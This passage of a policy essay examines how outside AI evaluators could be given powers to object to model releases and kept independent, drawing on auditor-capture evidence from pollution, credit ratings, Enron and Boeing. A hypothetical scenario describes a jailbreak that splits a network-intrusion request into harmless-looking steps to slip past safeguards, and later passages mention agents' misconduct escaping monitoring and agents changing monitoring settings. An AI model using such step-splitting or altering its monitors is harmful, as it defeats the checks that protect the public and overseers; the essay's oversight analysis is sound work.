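| Petition | None unless the regulator orders it | Evaluators use petitions for publicity; the regulator shelves them | Test results or documents as evidence; a reasoned decision within seven days |
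| Temporary delay | Five days, with one extension of 14 | An evaluator times it to spoil a launch, or acts for a rival lab | Evidence of severe harm; disclosure of funding; one delay per release without new evidence |
| Veto | No limit | The evaluator demands concessions, or the lab wins it over | A regulator's power to overrule within a fixed time |

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a group's views count in negotiations only if it can go to court when negotiation fails. Their argument suggests that even a right to comment or to get an answer would work better if evaluators could also file a petition, because a lab would then take their comments more seriously.

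The regulator also needs a standard for judging a petition. Ayres and Braithwaite present tripartism as a way to enforce rules that a legislature has already made, but AI law has few rules about which models are safe enough to release. Until it has more, an evaluator could object that a release would break the lab's own published safety framework or make its safety report materially false. A lab with a weak framework could then escape most objections, so the law should add a short list of severe harms that justify a petition regardless of the lab's framework.

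A temporary delay is justified mainly when nobody could undo the release. No later order can recall a model's weights once a lab has published them, but a lab that offers a model only through its own servers can still restrict it or switch it off. The threshold for delaying an open release should therefore be lower. Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping a faulty model in service when the new one would fix the fault, and the regulator should have to consider that.

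The evidence threshold should exclude speculation but not require certainty. An evaluator might have to give the model version, the method and the results, explain how serious harm could follow, and certify that the lab has had a chance to reply. Nuclear interveners have to meet a similar test, but they have months, while evaluators might have days. An evaluator should lose its accreditation if it knowingly files false evidence, but it should not be penalised for an honest mistake, because otherwise only rich organisations would dare to object.

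A veto is a bad idea even apart from the constitutional problem. If one evaluator holds it, a lab has to win over only that evaluator, which is much easier than capturing a regulator and several independent groups. If several evaluators each hold one, the most cautious of them decides whether a model is released. Letting the regulator overrule the veto would solve this, but the veto would then be little more than a long delay.

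All the stronger forms depend on a regulator that can decide quickly and has the power to stop a release. The United States doesn't yet have one, although the federal bills that let the government block models would create one. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model, but neither an alert nor a complaint under the AI Act pauses anything. A right tied to public release would also not cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To cover them, the law would need to let evaluators object before a lab puts a model into wide internal use.

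### A 30-day window

Suppose a law requires labs to give accredited evaluators access to a major model 30 days before release. A lab has promised in its safety framework not to release a model that can break into company networks unless the model's safeguards reliably block requests to do so. On day 12, an evaluator finds that splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps gets past the safeguards in 31 of 40 attempts.

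The evaluator sends its transcripts to the lab, which has three days to reply. On day 15, the lab reasonably objects that the practice network was too easy. The evaluator repeats the test on a harder network and succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts. On day 18, it petitions the regulator, whose staff have seven days to decide. The staff repeat ten of the attempts, and four succeed.

Meanwhile, the lab builds a filter that looks at a whole conversation instead of single requests. It gives the evaluator the new version on day 22, and the attack now works once in 40 attempts. On day 25, the regulator lets the release go ahead on schedule, provided the lab watches for split requests and reports what it finds after a month.

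If the evaluator instead finds the fault on day 28, it has no time for a petition but can ask for a temporary delay. On day 29, an official checks that the filing meets the threshold and orders a five-day pause, which moves the release from day 30 to day 34. If the filter isn't ready by then, the regulator can extend the pause once, to day 48. The lab therefore loses at most 18 days unless the regulator finds its own legal grounds to block the model.

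The evaluator might also have been wrong, perhaps because the lab had accidentally switched off the safeguards on the test account. If the lab can show this from its logs, the official lifts the pause on day 29, and the release goes ahead the next day.

If the evaluator had a veto, the argument could continue after the repair. The evaluator might insist that one success in 40 is still too many, and the lab might reply that no safeguard is perfect. The regulator should decide how much risk is acceptable. It might reasonably let the lab run the model on its own servers but not publish the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the new filter.

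## What does evidence from other industries show about captured auditors?

An evaluator with the right to object to a release may stay silent because the lab has won it over, and people may then take its silence as a sign that the model is safe. Auditors of factories, banks and aircraft have a long history of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, or some other interest, instead of the public. Researchers have measured some of this capture.

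### How auditors become lenient

When auditors go easy on a client, bribery is rarely the reason. The table lists the usual reasons and the kind of remedy for each.

| Route | What happens | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Clients hire auditors they expect to be lenient, so auditors compete on leniency | Someone else chooses and pays |
| Repeat business | The auditor softens this year's report to keep next year's contract, or to sell the client other services | A fixed term, and a ban on other services |
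| Future jobs | The auditor's staff hope to work for the client | A waiting period |
| Information | The client supplies the records and explanations, and can be less helpful to a critic | A right to the records, and independent measurement |
| Shared outlook | The auditor comes to find the client's assumptions natural | Rotation, or reviewers with a different background |

None of these remedies replaces the others. Even if a government paid every auditor, an auditor who hoped to work for the client next year would still have a reason to be lenient. A waiting period before taking such a job wouldn't help an auditor who sees only the files the client chooses.

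### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

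Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

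Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly split 473 plants into 233 that would follow a new system in 2009 and 2010 and 240 that would stay with the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
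4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got $700 per audit and the most accurate half got $1,050.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for airborne particles. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

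| Share of readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the new system didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

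About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues have good evidence that those readings were genuine.

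Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator treated the worst polluters most harshly, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10 per cent of the regulator's actions when a plant was over the limit by less than 50 per cent, but more than 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A lab that faced an honest evaluator but no regulator with similar powers would have less reason to change.

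### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant in the new system got all three. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own, but its timing wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, because without repeat readings an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. They also note that their study lasted only two years, and that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

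Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but it didn't adopt everything the experiment had tested. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still checking reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well Gujarat's version works. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

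Evidence from other countries is mixed. Italy stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of their towns' budgets and assigned auditors at random instead. Vannutelli found that the towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. In South Korea, the regulator has sometimes picked a company's auditor. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no improvement in measures such as the hours auditors worked when it did.

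Under a newer Korean scheme, companies choose their auditors for six years and the regulator then chooses for three. A study of its first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, found that audit quality fell on average but rose at companies that had kept the same auditor for about six years or more. Other research links the scheme to better financial reporting. Companies quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* argue that the prospect of a new auditor caused the improvement, because signs of accounting manipulation had already fallen in the year before the switch. These companies have an interest in continuing to choose their own auditors, but the timing supports their argument.

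The Korean results suggest that a new auditor knows less about the client but is more independent of it, and that changing auditors is worthwhile mainly after a long relationship. The research on long relationships is shaky, however. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) points out that most studies compare different pairs of clients and auditors, and pairs that stay together may differ from the start. Changing evaluators could be very disruptive in AI, since a new one may need months to understand a lab's monitoring. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn.

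### Ratings, side payments and future jobs

Credit rating agencies tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, but earn most of their revenue from the borrowers. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) describes a study of 30 years of ratings, which found that Moody's was more lenient on the kinds of debt that earned it more money. According to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (2011), no A-rated government debt defaulted in that time, compared with 1.8 per cent of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2 per cent of A-rated structured products, which are securities built from bundles of loans. Structured products were new and complicated, so honest mistakes could explain some of the gap.

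Honest mistakes are a less likely explanation for what happened in India, where rating agencies also sold their clients other services. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that an agency rated a company higher than other agencies did if the company bought such services from it. These companies also defaulted more often, which suggests that the higher ratings didn't come from the agency knowing its client better. Both effects grew with the amount paid. VoxEU's *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services* suggests that the bias arises because the fee for a rating often follows a fixed schedule, while a client can pay whatever it likes for advice.

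This finding applies fairly well to AI, because a lab can easily adjust benefits such as METR's free use of models. However, nobody has shown that free credits have changed an evaluator's conclusions.

Changing who pays may just change the direction of the bias. The rating agency Egan-Jones charges investors instead of borrowers. Fazeli (2020) found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helped investors hold risky bonds without setting aside the extra capital that regulators would otherwise require. Governments, insurers and donors who pay for AI evaluations would also have their own interests.

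The prospect of a future job can also affect how credit analysts rate companies. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts who later joined a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they moved, but did not inflate those of other companies. However, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, so the hope of a job can also encourage good work. A lab might similarly want to hire the evaluator who found the most faults in its models, but it would have less reason to hire one who had publicly criticised its managers.

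### Financial audits after Enron

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to inspect auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

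The auditing of American public companies seems to work reasonably well. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that serious errors requiring these companies to correct their accounts have been relatively rare since 2007, judged against a common benchmark of 5 per cent. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the limits on auditors' other services have also worked so far.

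The figures from Doxey and colleagues begin in 2005, three years after the law, so they can't show how much the law helped. They also include only the errors that someone found. Nineteen of the 20 company audit committee members whom Doxey and colleagues interviewed said that audit quality was strong, but audit committees choose the auditors, so they would be unlikely to say otherwise. Inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for following checklists while missing larger problems.

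Still, this record is the best argument that a client can pay its own auditor without ruining the audit. American accountants work under detailed standards, regular inspections and the threat of lawsuits. AI evaluators are subject to very little of this, so letting labs pay for their own audits is riskier than letting public companies do so.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers certify parts on its behalf. Boeing eventually certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent of the employees acting for the government felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to stay on schedule.

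The surveys don't prove that the pressure caused the crashes, and commercial flying has been exceptionally safe despite its long use of in-house certifiers. In AI, the closest equivalent to these certifiers is a lab's own safety staff. Outside evaluators often rely on the staff's tests and explanations, as METR did when it used benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. If the staff are afraid to report a bad result, even an honest evaluator can repeat their mistake.

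### Academics and non-profits

Sponsors' money seems to influence even academic researchers, who usually have tenure, a professional reputation and no contract to renew. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed research comparing drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Companies may mainly sponsor studies of products they already expect to succeed, which would explain part of the difference without bias.

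That explanation doesn't work for research on passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on its health effects. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviewers were all summarising much the same research. The industry may have chosen people who already agreed with it instead of changing anyone's mind, but the public got misleading reviews either way. A lab could likewise fund academics who have always thought that AI risks are exaggerated, without influencing what they write. Donors who think AI is extremely dangerous could have the opposite effect.

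Carbon offsets show that a non-profit can be part of a system with conflicts of interest. Verra, a non-profit, runs the largest registry of projects that sell credits for reducing emissions. The projects hire auditors from a list that Verra approves, and Verra charges a fee for the credits it issues. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a University of Pennsylvania study of 95 projects that got through this system despite significantly overstating their benefits. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the researchers chose those projects from 2,485 because they already knew the benefits were overstated. That selection does mean the study can't show how often Verra's auditors fail, but the 95 cases show that approved auditors and a non-profit registry did not prevent some serious failures.

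### A handful of labs and evaluators

The Gujarat experiment had 473 plants and 42 audit firms in its first year, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. There are only a handful of leading frontier AI labs. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety, including those at government institutes. If only three organisations can do a certain evaluation, choosing one at random does little to stop a lab from building close ties with all three. A regulator might also hesitate to disqualify one of the three for a careless report.

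Having few clients can make auditors more lenient too. In 2015, the US government exempted about 10 per cent of non-profit organisations from compulsory audits of their federal grants. *Contagious Deregulation* reports that auditors who lost clients because of this became more lenient with their remaining clients. A commercial auditor with two AI labs as clients could feel the same pressure. An evaluator funded by donations would at least keep its income if a lab dropped it.

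Gujarat's auditors had to compare a measurement with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same pipe. Some AI evaluations can be checked in a similar way. If a lab keeps the tested version of a model available, another team can rerun a hacking test and compare the scores, so repeat tests and accuracy bonuses could work for such evaluations. They would work less well for judging whether a lab's safety argument supports its conclusion, because there is no correct measurement to compare that judgement with.

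Carbon offset auditors already face this problem. Cynthia Giles, who co-wrote the Pennsylvania study, told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that auditors may interpret evidence in a client's favour without intending to. An AI evaluator could do the same by describing a weak safeguard as "promising" instead of "untested". The 80 per cent fall in false reports is therefore a poor guide to what the same reforms would achieve in AI.

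Duflo and colleagues suggest that concentrating the market in a few large auditors can make audits more reliable, because large auditors have more reputation to lose. METR and Apollo certainly have reputations to lose. But Duflo and colleagues add that, in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

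## How could AI evaluators be chosen, paid and kept independent?

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the partnership. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay because neither existed yet.

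Accenture also has a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models, and a joint business group centred on them. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report from Faculty could therefore embarrass Accenture's consultants, who recommend Claude to their clients.

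The AI Evaluator Forum said in an open letter, published on the day of the appointment, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. Accenture fails that condition. Anthropic's definition of independence, published in October, is looser. It rules out owning shares in the lab or depending on it financially or operationally, but a firm as big as Accenture could argue that it depends on no single partner.

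The appointment still has some merit. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building that capacity. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which most safety researchers don't, and its staff presumably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's staff do. But Anthropic could have used part of its investment to start the pooled fund it says it would prefer, and let someone else choose the evaluator.

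### METR's money and friends

METR takes no payment from labs. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, for its October assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a lab stopped providing free use, the roughly $71 million that donors committed in six months would buy a lot of ordinary model use.

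Donors may prefer certain findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. These links don't show that any donor has tried to change a finding. But a donor with shares in a lab might prefer a mild report, and a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Readers can't allow for either preference without knowing who the donors are and what they own, and Bak-Coleman says that the forum's AEF-1 standard lets evaluators leave their donors' stakes undisclosed.

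METR's personal ties have attracted more attention than its funding. Curi reported in September that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers the concern well for the Hugging Face report, but not for later work. In November METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it would do well to explain how it keeps the marriage from influencing its judgements about OpenAI.

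METR has openly stated that some staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026), who quotes this statement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic altogether if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well placed to judge what models can do. Both points are true, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a lab would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

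Some ties are easier to avoid. One member of METR's October team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures. The AEF-1 checklist asks only whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the lab or its direct competitors, so METR could correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman gives two more examples of ties that this question misses:

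- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI.
- A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to the company's safety documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute over an AI evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, an updated version of the FrontierMath paper disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

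Many people learned of this only in January 2025, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems. Critics pointed out that a company with the answers could train a model on them. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and that it was holding back a set of problems OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch conceded that its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors.

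In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. It was willing to publish this figure even though it was well below the one from OpenAI, its funder. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. The funding seems to have considerably reduced trust in Epoch without biasing its result. Epoch could have avoided most of that loss by disclosing the money from the start and keeping the answers from OpenAI, whose models would be tested.

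### When is a tie evidence of bias?

To show that a tie biases evaluations, researchers would need to compare evaluators with and without that tie on the same question, as they have for credit ratings. Nobody has published such a comparison for frontier AI. The evidence consists of individual cases, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

METR followed its critical review of May 2026 with another mixed verdict on Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that simply served Anthropic would be unlikely to have written that. But METR's staff have admitted that worry about future access affected how they drafted the Hugging Face report.

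An unflattering finding is good evidence that the evaluator was independent on that occasion. A flattering finding from an evaluator with close ties to the developer is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either bias or a safe model. Proof of bias is rarely available, so most professions have rules about conflicts of interest instead of waiting for it. The test in METR's own policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment", so an evaluator can fail it without having distorted any results.

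### Do evaluators help labs look overseen?

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes a harsher criticism, which would apply even to evaluators with no ties at all. It argues that outside evaluation does more harm than good and has ended up helping AI corporations. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and thinks the money and talent spent on evaluation should go into campaigns like ControlAI's.

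The essay's argument starts from Apollo Research's published account of how evaluations reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action after a worrying result. According to the essay, no such regulations existed, and no lab had ever had to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. Meanwhile, evaluators tested the labs' products without pay and listed the labs as partners, which made the labs look supervised. Unnamed insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise AI companies publicly without losing access to their models.

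The essay's main objection is that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. If leading experts warn that a technology might kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it won't. Evaluators instead let development continue unless somebody can demonstrate that a particular model is dangerous. They also can't certify safety, and Britain's AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". If the evaluators find nothing, the lab carries on, and critics have to explain what the tests missed.

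Readers who replied to the essay raised several objections. One listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and the acts in New York and California, and credited evaluators with helping to get such laws passed. Another argued that legislators find it easier to require what organisations already do. In a reply about the burden of proof, a reader cited the history of American drug regulation. Companies could once sell almost any drug, and the government could not demand proof that drugs worked until 1962, after a scandal and decades of weaker rules. On this view, evaluators are building what a stricter law would need.

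The reply about existing laws only partly answers the complaint. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so Apollo's assumption about audits is starting to come true. But Illinois doesn't require a lab to hold back a model after a bad audit, and no American law yet makes the release of a frontier model depend on an evaluator's findings. Evaluations have still achieved something without such laws, since labs have fixed faults that outside testers found.

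The burden of proof depends on what an evaluator does. METR has to find dangerous abilities when it tests a model for them, but when it reviews a risk report, the lab has to make a convincing case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's case inadequate but accepted its conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests. An unpaid outsider therefore completed the company's argument, which is close to what the essay complains about. If the law had required Anthropic to repair its own argument before releasing the model, the burden would have stayed with the company.

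### Labels for how much an audit can show

Labs would find it harder to pass off a light test as oversight if every evaluation were labeled by how strong a conclusion it could support. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions that lean heavily on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
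| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the labs closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller check of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough assurance to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October assessment probably comes closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. But METR answered only one question, about the speed of research, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broad look at the company's risks.

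Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. An auditor might conclude that a lab's monitoring works as long as agents can't change its settings. If the lab later gives some agents that permission, it could no longer cite the audit. For products that change every few weeks, an expiry rule may protect the public better than a more thorough annual report.

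The levels don't measure independence. An evaluator with excellent access could still be waiting for a job offer from the lab, so readers need to know about the evaluator's conflicts of interest as well as the level. The scheme's designers also have a stake in it, because they include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would get more work if audits became standard.

### What each remedy costs when experts are few

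Most remedies for capture use up expert time or bar some experts from certain work. This is a nuisance in accounting, which has plenty of qualified people. AI evaluation has fewer, so a badly designed rule could leave nobody competent to do the work.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Cost where experts are few | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | The lab's power to pick a lenient evaluator | A poor match, or little real choice | Draw lots among those qualified for that particular risk |
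| Pooled levy | Fear of losing a lab's fees | Very little expert time, but arguments over who pays | Labs contribute voluntarily until a law exists |
| Rotation | Friendship and shared assumptions | Months spent learning how a new lab works | Change the team's leader and keep some members |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job, or loyalty to a former employer | Idle experts, and fewer recruits | Restrict work on one lab, not on the whole field |
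| Repeat checks | Careless or invented results | A second team's time, and a preserved copy of the model | Repeat a random sample |
| Several evaluators per lab | Dependence on one team's outlook | Experts spread thinly | Have two teams answer the most important question |
| Published conflicts | Hidden ties | Some privacy and an hour of paperwork | One short standard form |
| Overseer of auditors | Any of these problems, if it inspects properly | It hires people who could be evaluating | Borrow inspectors from accounting and aviation |

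The obvious first step is to publish evaluators' conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1, which is about 19 pages long, with the conflict policy of the main association of medical journal editors, which is about one page. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AI evaluators could disclose jobs, consulting, job talks, shares and close relationships over the same period, along with their donors' holdings in AI companies. In such a small field, nearly everyone would have something to declare, so the disclosure form should distinguish a former colleague from a spouse or a pending job offer. Disclosure alone won't make a biased evaluator fair, and readers who see a conflict on every form may stop paying attention.

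Cooling-off periods need more care. Brundage and colleagues want them both for lab staff who become auditors and for auditors who join labs. If anyone who left a lab had to wait two years before doing any evaluation, METR's recruit from Anthropic would have nothing to do, and other lab staff who wanted to help would probably stay where they were. Banning evaluators from working for any lab afterwards could also put off young researchers, who don't know where their careers will lead.

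Bak-Coleman describes a gentler rule used by the American heart associations. A member of a panel writing medical guidelines who has ties to a relevant company, including a competitor of the one whose product is under review, can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule for AI, a former Anthropic engineer could help METR find the right logs at Anthropic but couldn't decide what the report concludes. Anyone in talks about a job at the lab should leave the team entirely, because it is easy to replace one person for a few weeks.

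The rule about competitors matters because labs invest in other AI firms. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also has reason to be careful, since Goodfire helps it debug training.

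Several evaluators at one lab are less useful if they never examine the same thing. OpenAI chose four organisations but gave them largely different jobs, so readers can't compare two answers to the same question. The organisations may also think alike. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman, and many members of the forum grew with money from the effective altruism movement. It would be worth asking METR and Faculty, for instance, to judge the same Anthropic safety claim separately. Friendships and the need for access are the main threats to METR's independence, while money is the main threat to Faculty's, so agreement between them would mean more than agreement between two teams with the same friends and funders.

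Repeat checks can work the same way for judgements as for measurements. A second team could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment and write its own conclusion without seeing METR's. That needs a few weeks of expert time, far less than a second investigation. A wide gap between the two conclusions would show readers how uncertain the answer is.

Letting a regulator assign evaluators carries a different risk, because an administration could send its favourites to every lab. Some White House officials already distrust METR. Assignment was one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment, which cut false pollution reports by 80 per cent, but those auditors were plentiful and had no political enemies. A random draw among accredited organisations would protect evaluators from officials as well as from labs. If only two organisations can test for a certain danger,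 the draw should at least decide which of them leads and which repeats the work.

### A levy with illustrative figures

Anthropic says the remedy it would prefer is a pooled levy. Labs would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators, and a lab's bill wouldn't depend on what the evaluators found. American public companies already pay a compulsory fee for the board that inspects their auditors.

METR's October assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. If an expert costs $500,000 a year, including security and office costs, the labour cost about $265,000.

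Suppose a law covers five labs, and each gets a permanent team of six evaluators, plus two people from other organisations who repeat tests and write second opinions.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 5 labs × 6 people × $500,000 | $15 million |
| Repeat checks and second opinions | 5 labs × 2 people × $500,000 | $5 million |
| Computing power and model use at normal prices | 5 labs × $3 million | $15 million |
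| Secure rooms, equipment and legal advice | 5 labs × $1 million | $5 million |
| Overseer of auditors | 12 people × $500,000 | $6 million |
| Questions from civil society groups | 20 questions × $100,000 | $2 million |
| Reserve for incidents | | $2 million |
| **Total** | | **$50 million** |

Each of the five labs pays a flat fee of $2 million, which raises $10 million. The other $40 million comes from a charge on revenue. If the labs earn $160 billion between them, the charge is $250,000 for every $1 billion. A lab with $60 billion in revenue pays $17 million in total, or just under 0.03 per cent of its revenue. A lab with $5 billion pays $3.25 million. The plan includes a flat fee because a small lab can build a dangerous model too, and its evaluators cost just as much.

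Suppose the evaluators at the largest lab report that its monitoring misses half of the agents' misconduct. If the lab paid them directly, it could hire someone else next year. Under the levy, the lab owes $17 million whatever they write, and they stay for the rest of a three-year term unless the overseer finds that they did poor work. The fund also buys the evaluators' model use at the normal price. That money goes back to the labs, but a lab can no longer hint that free credits might run out.

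The money would not be hard to find. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity with Accenture, four times the cost of the whole scheme. People would be much scarcer. The scheme needs 52, not counting anyone who works on the groups' questions or on incidents, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred. Legislators might have to start with the two or three largest labs and add the others as evaluators train new staff.

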